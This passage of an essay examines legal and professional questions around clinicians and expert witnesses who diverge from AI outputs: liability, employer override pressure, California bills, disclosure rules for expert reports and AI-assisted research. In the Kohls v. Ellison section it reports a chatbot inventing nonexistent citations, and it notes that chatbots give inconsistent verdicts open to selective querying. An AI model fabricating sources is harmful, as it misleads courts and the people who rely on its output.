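These percentages are not probabilities of losing a lawsuit, because participants read a short story and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides argue about how visible the bleed was and how far anyone should trust the software, and then they deliberate. If 73% of individuals favour the patient, a jury of twelve would start with about nine votes for the patient, compared with six if 50% do. Deliberation could turn that difference into a much larger gap in verdicts, or good expert evidence could remove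 it.

The chemotherapy studies are less direct evidence about verdicts, because they measured how reasonable a decision seemed. Only one average in the table is below the midpoint of the scale, so participants often considered one decision less reasonable than another without considering it unreasonable.

The vignettes also start after the harm has happened. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's legal risk depends on both the chance of harming the patient and the chance of being found liable afterwards. If a physician is confident that the AI's recommendation is dangerous, following it to look reasonable in court could increase her legal risk as well as endanger the patient.

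Court cases can't yet show whether jurors punish doctors for overriding an AI, because most malpractice claims settle privately and those that go to trial can take years. The experiments may still affect settlements, since lawyers negotiate based on what they think a jury would do. A doctor who has read that jurors punish overrides may also change her behaviour, whether or not real juries do.

### What physicians expect

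For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians expected to carry the responsibility themselves. The title comes from a physician who said that, as the prescriber, they would feel much more comfortable after talking to the patient's specialist and documenting the conversation. Almost all the physicians wanted to keep consulting colleagues, even when they agreed with the tool.

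Another physician had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor followed a colleague's advice, departed from professional guidelines and was held liable for the patient's injury. The witness expected the same rule to apply to advice from an AI. If that is right, "the AI recommended it" is a weak defence for unusual treatment, and weaker than the mock jurors' ratings suggested.

The physicians were especially unsure about what the tool would record. They already have to click through the most serious US drug-safety warnings, and those clicks become part of the medical record. They didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would be recorded in the same way, or whether a correction they typed into the tool could be used against them. Some would avoid the tool for this reason. One would email the medical director about its errors rather than use the feedback button. Fear of liability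 can thus make doctors use AI less as well as comply with it more, and it can keep developers from hearing about the mistakes doctors notice.

A radiologist can't always avoid an AI tool, because its flag may appear on the scan automatically. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read head CTs remotely with such a tool. Only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, but 21 said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. At least 19 therefore felt legally vulnerable without trusting the AI's contrary result. One commented that the AI "could potentially 'frame' me". Some results arrived late, and respondents worried about flags that appeared after they had signed the report. Such a flag would leave a record of a disagreement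 they had no chance to consider.

The survey shows that a doctor can distrust an AI result and still fear rejecting it, though most respondents didn't say they felt vulnerable, and the survey didn't measure whether the worried radiologists changed their reports. Psychiatrists in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were similarly wary of the legal risk if their own assessment of a patient conflicted with an AI recommendation, such as a suicide-risk flag. A psychiatrist's assessment may be harder to defend later than a CT reading, because there is no image for another expert to re-read.

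### Employers and the right to override

An employer can pressure staff to follow the AI even when a lawsuit is unlikely, most simply by making it more work to override the AI than to follow it. According to MeriTalk, US Senator Ed Markey told a Senate hearing that some nurses can't override clinical software without permission. Requiring written reasons can have a similar effect. It is sensible to record the reasons for rejecting a serious warning, as the New Zealand guidance described earlier asks doctors to do. But if a hospital requires reasons only for overrides, a busy nurse with a mild doubt will find it easier to agree with the AI.

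In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, California Assemblymember Liz Ortega said she had heard from nurses and other health workers that their bosses expected them to follow the AI's output. By her account, they risked retaliation if they overrode it and got the blame if they followed it and it was wrong.

These accounts come from politicians campaigning for new laws, and they don't establish how often employers punish anyone for overriding the AI. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* reports that when nurses' representatives complained that hospitals were using AI to replace clinical work, a spokesperson for the health system Kaiser Permanente replied that clinicians make the care decisions and AI only supports them. Even if that is the policy, a nurse could still feel unable to disagree with the AI.

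Ortega's bill, AB 2575, addressed both workplace pressure and liability. According to an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), it would have barred employers from retaliating against health workers for overriding an AI system or for relying on one. Employers would have had to explain in writing how the system worked, what its limits were and what data it used. The bill would also have stopped developers from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the output.

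The bill passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He praised its aims and urged lawmakers to try again, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The same day, he signed a related bill, AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices will have to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs care. The law also bars them from letting AI independently perform clinical work that requires a licence.

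A right to use one's judgement is weaker than protection from punishment for using it. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) draws this distinction in discussing the two bills, since judgement stays with the clinician but the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law. A nurse who lost shifts after overriding an algorithm might argue that her employer had failed to take "reasonable steps", but she would have a much clearer case under an explicit ban on retaliation.

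In October 2025, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act*, which would protect health professionals who override AI outputs. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to a committee.

Protection of this kind would help most with pressure from managers. It would do little for the radiologist, whose main fear is a patient's lawsuit. Giving clinicians immunity for every override would be a poor solution, because some overrides are careless. The experiments suggest a narrower remedy, which is to ensure that a jury hears how often the tool's flags are wrong and whether the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing a flag.

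### What override rates can show

How often professionals override an AI might indicate whether they are under pressure to follow it. Override rates in public services vary widely. They were about 11% for the probation officers described earlier, 18% for the bail judges, and 30% for judges using a pretrial risk tool in a study that *Man and machine* reports.

A low override rate looks like evidence of automation bias, but it may only mean that the professional and the software usually reach the same answer. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) separates the two by modelling the decision that a judge would have made without the algorithm. Let *a* be the share of cases in which she would have agreed with it anyway, and *r* the chance that she gives way when she would have decided differently. Then:

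agreement rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Suppose a professional follows 90% of recommendations. If she would have made the same decision on her own in 90% of cases, *r* is zero and the algorithm has no influence on her. If she would have agreed in only 60%, her override rate is still 10%, but she gives way in three out of four disagreements, so *r* is 75%.

Telling these apart requires knowing what she would have decided alone. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But they had no job to lose and no defendant to consider, so the figure doesn't apply to a courtroom.

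Even a high value of *r* doesn't prove bias, because deferring is reasonable if the algorithm is usually right in such disagreements. The evidence on bail suggests that many judges would do better if they deferred more often. The value also doesn't show why someone deferred. The data look the same whether a probation officer trusts the score, fears the headlines if a low-risk client reoffends, or doesn't want to fill in the override form.

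An agency could learn more by asking staff to record their own decision before they see the score, and to mark any case where they followed the score without being persuaded by it. It could also stop requiring written justification for overrides in some offices for a few months. If overrides rose sharply there, the paperwork had probably been discouraging staff from acting on their disagreement, though the agency would still have to check whether the extra overrides were good decisions.

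## Whether to report a divergence or leave it out

At a hospital without AI tools, a radiologist misses a bleed on a head CT and the patient sues. The hospital's lawyers hire a second radiologist as an expert witness, and she concludes that the bleed is faint enough that a competent reader could easily have missed it. Then she runs the scan through a well-tested detection tool, which flags the bleed. She keeps her opinion, because software can detect things that a careful person would miss. But the judge may never hear about the flag unless she includes it in her report.

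Similar choices come up outside court, though courts have the most detailed rules. A judge needs to be able to test an opinion, while an emergency doctor mainly needs to know whether to keep the patient in hospital, so a divergence that belongs in a court report may only clutter a note to the doctor.

### What an expert owes the court

The best-known English statement of an expert witness's duties comes from *The Ikarian Reefer*, a 1993 case about whether a ship's owners had deliberately run it aground and set it on fire. The judge held that expert evidence should be the expert's independent work, uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation, and that an expert should consider material facts that could detract from her opinion. According to MFMac's *AI in the Court System* (2026), the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2016 that the same principles apply in Scottish civil cases, and using AI does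 not weaken them.

Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules and its practice direction apply these duties in the civil courts of England and Wales. If there is a range of opinion on a question, the expert must summarise it in her report and give reasons for her own view. She must also say who carried out any test or measurement she used for the report.

A contrary AI result could be part of the range of opinion, a test result, or neither. It fits badly into the range of opinion, which a judge wants to know because it shows where qualified people stand. Unlike a chatbot, those people can defend their views under questioning. If the chatbot's answer matches the published view of specialists, the expert should report and cite that view, and then it hardly matters that a chatbot led her to it.

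A detection tool's flag is much more like a test result, since researchers can measure how often the tool errs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) lends this comparison some support. It describes *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a family case in which an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to write a report. Family courts require experts to identify who carried out a test, and the judge thought that using AI could be similar to involving a third party, depending on how the expert used it.

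The expert radiologist could object that this requirement covers only tests she *used*, and that she didn't use a result she rejected. Even if she is right, she still has to consider facts that detract from her opinion. One such fact is that a tool with a known error rate flagged this scan, which bears on how visible the bleed was. Strictly, she has to consider such facts rather than list them, but the judge can't tell whether she considered the flag unless she mentions it. In two or three sentences, she could report the flag and explain why she thinks a person might still have missed the bleed.

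A casual chatbot answer is something like a tip, which the expert should follow up if it is plausible. It is neither a test nor an opinion in the relevant sense. Suppose a chatbot suggests looking at a particular slice of the scan, and she finds a faint density there. She has to address the density in her report, as she would if she had noticed it herself.

### Material the expert read and rejected

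US federal courts have a broader rule. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert hired to testify must include in her report the facts or data she *considered* in forming her opinions. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that courts commonly apply this to anything the expert received, read, reviewed or wrote in connection with her opinion, even if she later says she didn't rely on it. The party resisting disclosure generally has to show that she did not consider the material.

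An expert who reads an AI answer, thinks about it and rejects it has therefore considered it. Whether the answer counts as "facts or data" is a harder question. Before 2010 the rule covered "data or other information", and the drafters narrowed it mainly to protect lawyers' theories about the case. But they also told courts to read the new phrase broadly, so that it covers material from any source that contains "factual ingredients". A flag that marks a location on a scan probably qualifies. A chatbot answer that only says "I disagree" might not, but chatbot answers usually contain more than that. An answer that summarises records, cites literature or includes a calculation is likely to contain factual ingredients.

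The expert might instead argue that the exchange was part of a draft report, which Rule 26 protects. Scarinci Hollenbeck consider this a reasonable claim when AI writes up an analysis that the expert has substantially worked out herself, but they think exploratory questions, test results and calculations are less likely to qualify. The question "Is my conclusion wrong?" looks exploratory. Some courts have ordered experts to hand over their prompts, so she should assume that the other side may read the chatbot's reply.

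The rule still gives weaker protection against selective use of AI than it first appears to. Lawyers can hire a consulting expert who won't testify, and Rule 26 shields that person's opinions except in unusual circumstances. The consultant could run the scan through several AI tools and report the results to the lawyers, who could pass on only the favourable ones. The testifying expert would have to disclose whatever she received and considered, but she wouldn't know about the rest.

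### When a forensic system and an examiner differ

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must also give the defence any evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended this duty to evidence known only to others working on the government's behalf, such as the police. If a police fingerprint examiner identifies the defendant and the laboratory's software indicates a different person, the prosecutor can't avoid the duty by not asking about the software's result.

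English law sets a lower threshold. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Kingdom* notes that the UK has no statute specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, so this general duty has to cover AI results too.

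*R v Ward* shows what can go wrong when experts decide that a contrary result doesn't matter. Judith Ward was imprisoned for IRA bombings partly because government scientists said they had found traces of nitroglycerine. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions after learning, among other things, that the scientists had withheld experiments on whether boot polish could give a similar result. No AI was involved, but a forensic examiner who is sure of a match could just as easily dismiss the software's contrary result as a glitch and leave it out of the file.

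It isn't always obvious, though, whether a forensic system's output contradicts the examiner's conclusion. A fingerprint search is designed to return a list of candidates, nearly all of whom didn't leave the print, so ranking fifth doesn't clear the defendant. The defence would have much stronger evidence if a system tested for one-to-one comparisons gave a low score when comparing his print with the one from the scene.

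In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court took a narrow view of what prosecutors must disclose. A facial-recognition search had returned several possible matches for a man photographed selling drugs. Police settled on Willie Lynch, and the defence didn't get the photographs of the others. The court upheld his conviction, partly because he couldn't show that the other people looked like him, which is very hard to do without the photographs. It would be fairer to disclose the whole list, explain what a ranking means, and let the defence decide whether the list helps.

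### Results that nobody can interrogate

A court can also learn about an AI result and give it no weight. In *Abbott v MOD*, decided in April 2026, former members of the British armed forces said that military noise had damaged their hearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the court gave no weight to expert evidence based on one AI tool's output, because nobody could understand how the tool had reached its results or examine its workings. They add that the court did not analyse the point in detail.

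If the judge would ignore such a tool when it supports the expert, he should presumably ignore it when it contradicts her. This is a good argument against filling reports with results from obscure software, but it doesn't define "interrogate." Nobody can trace exactly how the head-CT tool turns pixels into a flag either, and if that disqualified it, courts would have to reject much well-tested software.

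A more useful example from the same judgment, *Abbott and Others v MoD* (Garnham, 2026), concerns ordinary hearing tests. Dr Gregory Nassar, an expert for the Ministry of Defence, thought that one claimant didn't need hearing aids. In court, he considered two later tests on which the man's hearing looked worse. He accepted that a decline of that size would ordinarily be noticeable, but thought the tests were unreliable because one had an incomplete form with the wrong date of birth and the other came from a machine that nobody had calibrated for over two years. The judge called him "a very impressive witness" who made concessions where appropriate.

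Nassar could question these results without explaining every circuit in the machine. People can question an AI tool in much the same way, by asking which version ran, what input it received, and how often it was right in similar cases. This only works if someone has established the right answers for a set of cases. That may be difficult for noise-induced hearing loss. Ruck Keene (2026) notes in *Causation and quantum in MOD hearing loss claims* that the condition has no gold-standard diagnostic measure.

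Another claimant before Garnham, Christopher Lambie, relied on actuarial tables to claim lost future earnings of more than six times his annual take-home pay, although he had never been out of work and had a secure job. The judge wrote that group statistics can be a useful starting point or cross-check but won't often displace an assessment of the individual. He set the tables aside and awarded a year's earnings, £64,800. He also explained the tables' approach and why he rejected it, so an appeal court could check his reasoning. An expert who rejects an AI risk score can likewise report the score and explain why they rejected it.

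### AI conclusions without an expert

The patient's lawyers could also run the scan through a detection tool and offer the result as evidence themselves, so the expert doesn't always decide what the court hears about the AI. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the US judiciary's evidence committee explained its proposed Rule 707 with almost the same example, an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis.

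Under the existing Rule 702, judges check whether expert testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, says that this check already covers AI that a testifying expert uses to reach her conclusion. It doesn't clearly cover an AI printout offered without an expert, or with a technician who only ran the system. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to those printouts. Under the version the committee revised in May 2026, the party offering a printout would ordinarily have to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. Other proof would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

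The rule would help a radiologist whose override ends up in court. An expert who had to justify the flag could hardly avoid discussing how often the tool's flags are wrong, and mock jurors were less harsh on an override when they had that information. But the rule would also apply to a defendant who wanted to show the jury a favourable forensic result he had obtained from the prosecution, and he might have to find and pay for an expert first. National Law Review reports that commenters had a similar worry about litigants with few resources.

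Even the right expert may not be able to get the information. National Law Review's *AI Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that a reliability hearing would probably require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data, which makers of proprietary tools are reluctant to reveal.

Rule 707 may never take effect. The Justice Department opposes it and thinks existing rules make it largely pointless, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. At a committee meeting on 15 October 2026, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

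Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposals now before the province's attorney general. The proposals sent out for consultation included a process for admitting AI outputs that appear within an expert's report. Neither Rule 707 nor a process like this would require an expert to disclose a result she had decided not to use.

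### The case for and against reporting

The simplest argument for reporting a divergence is candour. Readers of an expert's report or a scan report assume that the author hasn't left out important contrary evidence. Reporting also lets other people test the author's reasons. If the expert radiologist writes that the tool flagged the bleed but that it was too faint for a person to notice, the patient's expert can challenge that explanation, which nobody could do if the report left out the flag. A hospital also needs a record of disagreements to learn whether its staff or its software is usually right in them.

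The main argument against reporting a divergence is that reporting the AI's result gives it some authority, which is unwarranted if the tool is untested. A lawyer who reads "AI disagreed" aloud in court can make a random error sound like a suppressed second opinion. Reporting too many divergences would also make the important ones easier to miss, because many need no action, as was true of most of those in the English chest X-ray study.

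A duty to report may also discourage people from consulting AI. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, Rule 26's drafters narrowed the disclosure of drafts and lawyers' messages in 2010 partly because the old rule had led lawyers and experts to hide such communication. An expert who must reveal every contrary AI answer could decide never to check her work with AI, and so miss a chance to find a mistake. She could also check it on her own phone, which would make a contrary answer even harder for others to discover.

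Then there is selective querying, in which someone asks repeatedly until the AI agrees. If each run independently has a probability *p* of agreeing with her, the chance of at least one agreement in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a chatbot agrees with the expert only one time in five. If she asks five times, she has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer that agrees with her, and if she asks ten times, 89%. She could then truthfully write that she had consulted an AI model and it supported her. This is plausible, given how often the chatbots in Suzuki's test changed their verdicts.

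This is at least as good a reason to require experts who mention any chatbot answer to report all of them as it is to keep chatbot answers out of reports altogether, as some people might conclude. An expert who writes "The model agreed in one run out of five" is being honest and shows readers that the agreement is worth very little.

### A three-part test

A middle course is to report a divergence when three conditions hold:

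- someone has validated the tool for the question at hand
- the difference is material, meaning that it could reasonably change what the reader does
- the result was available before the professional made her decision

In the case of the radiologist with the flagged head CT, for example, researchers have tested her tool on thousands of head CTs for exactly this question, and the result is on her screen before she signs. The difference also looks material, because in the Stockholm data, when the best tool flagged scans that the first reader had called normal, at least 30% of the flags were real bleeds (17 out of at most 56).

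But a second look can change whether a flag is material. If a surgical clip sits exactly where the tool has drawn its mark, she can explain the flag and the chance of a bleed falls sharply, so she can leave it out of the report. If she sees nothing there, or a density that she thinks is *probably* a calcification, she hasn't explained the flag and should mention it. People who read scans can often dismiss false flags easily, so she would mention far fewer of them than if she reported every flag.

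Suppose an emergency doctor types a summary of a patient's chest pain into a general-purpose chatbot. The doctor thinks it is a strained muscle, and the chatbot suggests a tear in the aorta. Nobody has measured how often this chatbot is right when this doctor writes the summary, and the chatbot might answer differently a minute later. The first condition isn't met, so the doctor doesn't have to report that an AI disagreed.

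She still has to take the possibility seriously, because a torn aorta can kill within hours. She might measure the blood pressure in both arms and record any large difference, which is a warning sign. If she finds nothing, she can record that she considered a tear and why she thought it unlikely, as she would after a colleague's informal suggestion. The patient's later doctors then get the useful part of the chatbot's answer without giving it too much authority. General models are improving quickly, and a hospital could validate one for a defined task with a fixed prompt. Its answers would then meet the first condition too.

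The materiality test needs some changes, because the person applying it has just rejected the AI's answer and will tend to think the difference is immaterial. It would be better for her to ask what the reader would do if the AI were right, and then whether she can point to something specific that explains why the AI is wrong. Saying that she disagrees would not be a sufficient explanation.

A tool also has to be validated for the question being asked. A score validated for predicting rearrest doesn't establish whether someone will be violent, so a psychologist who disagrees with it about violence may not have a reportable divergence. But a professional who would have cited an unvalidated tool's result if it had supported her should also mention it when it goes against her, and not use the lack of validation as a reason to leave it out.

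The timing condition is a sensible way to decide whether the original report was complete, but a poor guide to what the professional should do next. It would be unfair to accuse a radiologist of hiding a flag that appeared after she had signed her report, but the patient may still be bleeding, so someone has to recheck the scan and correct the report if necessary. Similarly, an expert witness in England who changes her mind after exchanging reports must tell the other parties without delay.

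Finally, the test can't override the law. In an American federal court, an expert may have to disclose a contrary answer from an unvalidated chatbot because she considered it, though she can then explain why it deserves no weight. The guidance for expert witnesses that MFMac summarise has a different limitation. It calls for more safeguards the more an AI analysis influences the expert's conclusions. That works well for results she adopts, but a result she rejects may seem to have had no influence, even when the other side would most like to see it.

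### Colleagues and the medical record

The reader who can act soonest on a divergence is usually another clinician. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home because of a normal scan report might have kept the patient overnight if she had known about an unexplained AI flag. The radiologist can help her more by explaining where the doubt lies and what would change the plan than by writing only "AI flagged haemorrhage, not confirmed". For example, the radiologist could write that the software marked a spot in the left frontal lobe, that she thinks it is a calcification, and that she would repeat the scan if the patient becomes drowsy.

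If the flag is serious and unexplained, a phone call may be better than a line in the report. The call doesn't replace the written report, though, since a different doctor may be on duty in the morning.

Whether the medical record should also hold the AI's output is a separate question. The New Zealand guidance asks for a note when a doctor rejects an important AI recommendation, but that note is hard to understand later if the hospital has deleted the recommendation. Once the relevant rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to keep their automatically generated logs for at least six months. But a missed cancer can take much longer than that to become apparent, and a technical log may not contain the image that the doctor saw.

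Hospitals should keep the output of validated diagnostic tools for as long as they keep the scan. This exposes staff to some legal risk. But if the AI's flag will be kept anyway, as it already is at some hospitals, a radiologist who rejected it is better off with a same-day note explaining why than with no note. Casual chatbot exchanges don't need the same treatment unless they affected the patient's care.

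### Telling the patient

In *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, Karger (2026) asked 34 German patients what they would do if an AI-generated scan report suggested a serious illness, such as multiple sclerosis, and their doctor doubted it. Only one would have trusted the AI and gone ahead with treatment. A minority would have trusted the doctor without reservation. Most wanted a third opinion, and the vast majority thought a physician would have to review the AI's result again, even if more software was involved.

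Patients can only ask for a third opinion if they know about the disagreement, so these answers support telling them. The answers don't show that patients want to hear about every false alarm, because the scenario described a serious disease and the participants already knew about the disagreement. The participants were also unusually well educated and comfortable with technology, and the discussions ran from November 2022 to June 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

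English and Scottish law on consent is more precise about treatment decisions. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), it added that a doctor need not mention an alternative she doesn't consider reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion would support her.

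Under those rules, a treatment isn't a reasonable alternative just because software recommended it. Dr Parker, who wants to monitor a small clot, should discuss blood thinners because the guidelines allow them, and she would have to do so even if PE-TER didn't exist. PE-TER's disagreement is still worth mentioning if the patient is undecided, since it is some evidence that the choice is close. If PE-TER had instead recommended a drug the patient is allergic to, mentioning it would only cause alarm.

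Diagnosis is different, because the patient can't choose whether the scan shows a bleed. But a patient who goes home with an unexplained flag on their scan is taking a risk they can do something about. The radiologist or emergency doctor could tell them that the software marked a spot, that a specialist looked again and thinks it is harmless, and that they should come back at once if they develop a severe headache or become confused. A patient who can't bear the uncertainty can ask for another scan. If the radiologist has found a surgical clip under the mark, there is no real doubt left and no need to mention the flag.

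### What the employer needs

An employer needs to know about many more divergences than a patient or colleague does. A flag that the radiologist dismissed in five seconds doesn't belong in her report. But a hundred such flags could show that the latest version of the tool has started flagging surgical clips. A run of dismissed flags that turned out to mark real bleeds could show that a department is ignoring good advice. The hospital can see these patterns only if it counts every divergence, including trivial ones and those in which the professional changed her mind.

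The hospital rarely needs the professional to explain each divergence. Staff may already fear that a recorded disagreement will be used against them. If managers rank staff by how often they disagree with the software, people will learn to agree with it, and the records will no longer show when the software is wrong.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals a partial solution. It generally keeps analyses that a hospital prepares for an approved safety organisation out of lawsuits, so a hospital can study how often its radiologists wrongly dismiss flags without giving the results to patients' lawyers. The patient's own medical record has no such protection, so a hospital can't use the Act to hide a flag or the radiologist's note about it.

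## Whether expert witnesses must disclose AI used only for research

Suppose that before writing her report, the expert radiologist asks a chatbot to find studies of how often radiologists miss faint bleeds. It lists twelve. She reads the four that look most relevant and cites two. The chatbot hasn't assessed the scan, so there is no disagreement to report. But the patient's lawyers might still want to know that she used AI.

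In a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role. The Civil Justice Council cites the survey in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report from February 2026. The Council advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, where no rule yet deals specifically with experts' use of AI. It spent much of 2026 working out what such a rule should require.

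### The English proposal

In its interim report, the Council found it "difficult to see why using AI as a research tool" should always have to be disclosed, and thought the same about using AI to extract material from a large set of documents. But it worried that undisclosed AI use could let false evidence reach the court and could give one side's expert an unfair advantage over the other's.

The Council then proposed requiring experts to explain every use of AI except administrative ones, and to name the tools. Its examples of administrative uses were correcting spelling and grammar, transcription, accessibility software and formatting. Research wasn't among them, so the radiologist would have had to disclose the search even though the Council doubted it was worth disclosing.

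The Council's final report, issued on 29 October 2026, replaces the list of exempt uses with a test based on the AI's effect. According to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), an expert would have to make a declaration only if her use of AI "generates or influences the substantive content" of her report.

So whether research is exempt depends on what counts as influence. Under the Council's definition, an AI tool influences content if it doesn't produce the content but "affects its selection, analysis, development or evaluation". This definition almost certainly applies to experts, although Lewis Silkin give it when discussing witnesses of fact, who testify about what they saw or did. The recommendation for experts uses the same two verbs, and the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that the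 Council's concern extends to opinions and reasoning, which courts hire experts to provide and witnesses of fact generally aren't allowed to give.

A witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not influenced her statement, so a broad definition could stop her from using AI for much at all. The same definition would mostly mean more declarations for an expert, who may let AI influence her report as long as she explains how.

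A declaration would have to give the court and the other side enough information to test the evidence, including the method and why AI was suitable for the task. Whether the declaration would have to name the tool is less clear. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) says an expert should disclose details of the tool, while Lewis Silkin says this is required only where scrutiny depends on it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group behind the report, has said that experts would have to name the tool "exceptionally although not always", which supports Lewis Silkin's reading.

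In the interim report, the Council worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility onto it. This is a reasonable concern about a lawyer's written argument, which the judge can assess without knowing what software helped write it. It is a weaker reason for experts to leave out the tool's name when they describe their methods, because nobody can look up how often a tool errs without knowing which tool it was.

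None of the recommendations is in force, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee has to decide whether to adopt them. Gowling WLG think changes could come in the April 2027 update to the rules. The Council is also revising its 2014 guidance for experts.

*UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) quotes Smith telling a conference of expert witnesses that they could face searching cross-examination if they don't properly indicate AI use that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. "Even indirectly" is broad enough to include the radiologist's search. The speech doesn't change the law, but an expert would be unwise to ignore it. Smith also suggested that experts tell their solicitors in advance how they intend to use AI, even if nobody has asked.

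### Professional guidance and courts elsewhere

*Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which The Academy of Experts published in January 2026, is less strict about research. It divides uses of AI into prohibited, high-risk and low-risk, and classes research as low-risk. An expert "may not need" to tell her instructing lawyers about a low-risk use, though she should be ready to explain it under cross-examination. But research into a subject she doesn't know at all may be high-risk, presumably because she is less likely to spot a mistake.

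The guidance is slightly inconsistent on this point. A table of examples at the end rates a simple internet search as very low risk, but rates research on *familiar* topics as medium, because the AI may invent sources. The main text has no medium category, so it doesn't settle whether a medium-risk use should be disclosed. But it advises an expert with any doubt about the risk to tell her lawyers, and a medium rating seems like reason enough for doubt.

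An expert who tells her own lawyers that she used AI protects the client, who may have forbidden it or be worried about confidential documents, but the other side may never learn of it. On disclosure to the court, the Academy only advises experts to check the applicable rules and discuss the question with their lawyers.

Australia's position is less clear. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) defines generative AI as systems that create text, images, audio or video from a user's prompt. According to Cyber Daily, expert reports must disclose where generative AI has been used, and experts may offer only their own opinion and reasoning. People who break the rules can face costs orders.

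If "used" includes research, an Australian expert has to disclose that a chatbot found her one paper. She might not have to disclose that an older kind of classifier sorted 40,000 documents for her, because it doesn't generate anything, even though it probably affected her report much more. The Council's test avoids this problem because it depends on the AI's effect, not the kind of tool. But "disclose where" could mean only that the expert must identify the passages AI wrote, in which case she wouldn't have to disclose either use.

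Canada's Federal Court has a narrower rule. Its notice on AI, updated in May 2024, requires a declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content. Using AI only to suggest changes to something a person has written doesn't require one. An expert who uses AI to find a paper, then reads it and writes about it herself, wouldn't need one either. The Supreme Court of New South Wales is stricter, since its practice note restricts the use of AI itself in preparing expert reports.

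### Four kinds of research

"Research" includes some tasks that can distort an expert's opinion much more than others. The table applies the English proposal to four research tasks. The middle column gives predictions, because no court has yet applied the Council's definition.

| Use of AI | Declaration under the English proposal? | What the other side needs to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a paper that the expert then reads | Arguably, but with little benefit | The paper |
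| Filtering thousands of documents | Yes | The instructions, the tool and what it rejected |
| Summarising papers the expert doesn't read | Yes, if she relies on the summaries | The summaries and the papers |
| Checking a calculation | Only if the check affected the figure or her support for it | The calculation |

#### Finding a paper

The radiologist's search meets the literal definition of influence because it affected which studies she selected. A library catalogue or a colleague's suggestion would have affected her selection too, but nobody expects experts to list those. The declaration is meant to let other people test the evidence. They can test her use of a study by reading the study, and knowing that a chatbot found it wouldn't help them much.

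Whether experts must disclose AI used only for research depends on whether they read the papers it finds. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration that Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, had prepared with help from GPT-4o. The declaration cited two articles that didn't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded it in January 2025. She wrote that she did not fault Hancock for using AI for research, but that he had failed to check its output.

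The Civil Justice Council cites *Kohls* as a case in which failing to disclose AI use could lead to false evidence. That is true only in a limited sense, because a declaration that said "I used AI for research" would still have cited fake articles, though the disclosure might have prompted someone to look them up sooner. Provinzino made a more practical suggestion, that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI to draft a declaration and what they did to verify the results.

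The search itself does matter in one situation, when an expert makes a claim about the literature as a whole. Suppose the radiologist writes that "the literature shows" competent readers often miss bleeds like this one. Her claim also covers studies she didn't find. If she had asked the chatbot for studies showing that radiologists miss faint bleeds, it might have left out those in which they usually caught them. The court would then get a misleading picture even if every paper on her list were genuine and she described each one accurately. An expert who makes a claim like this should explain how she searched, whether or not she used AI.

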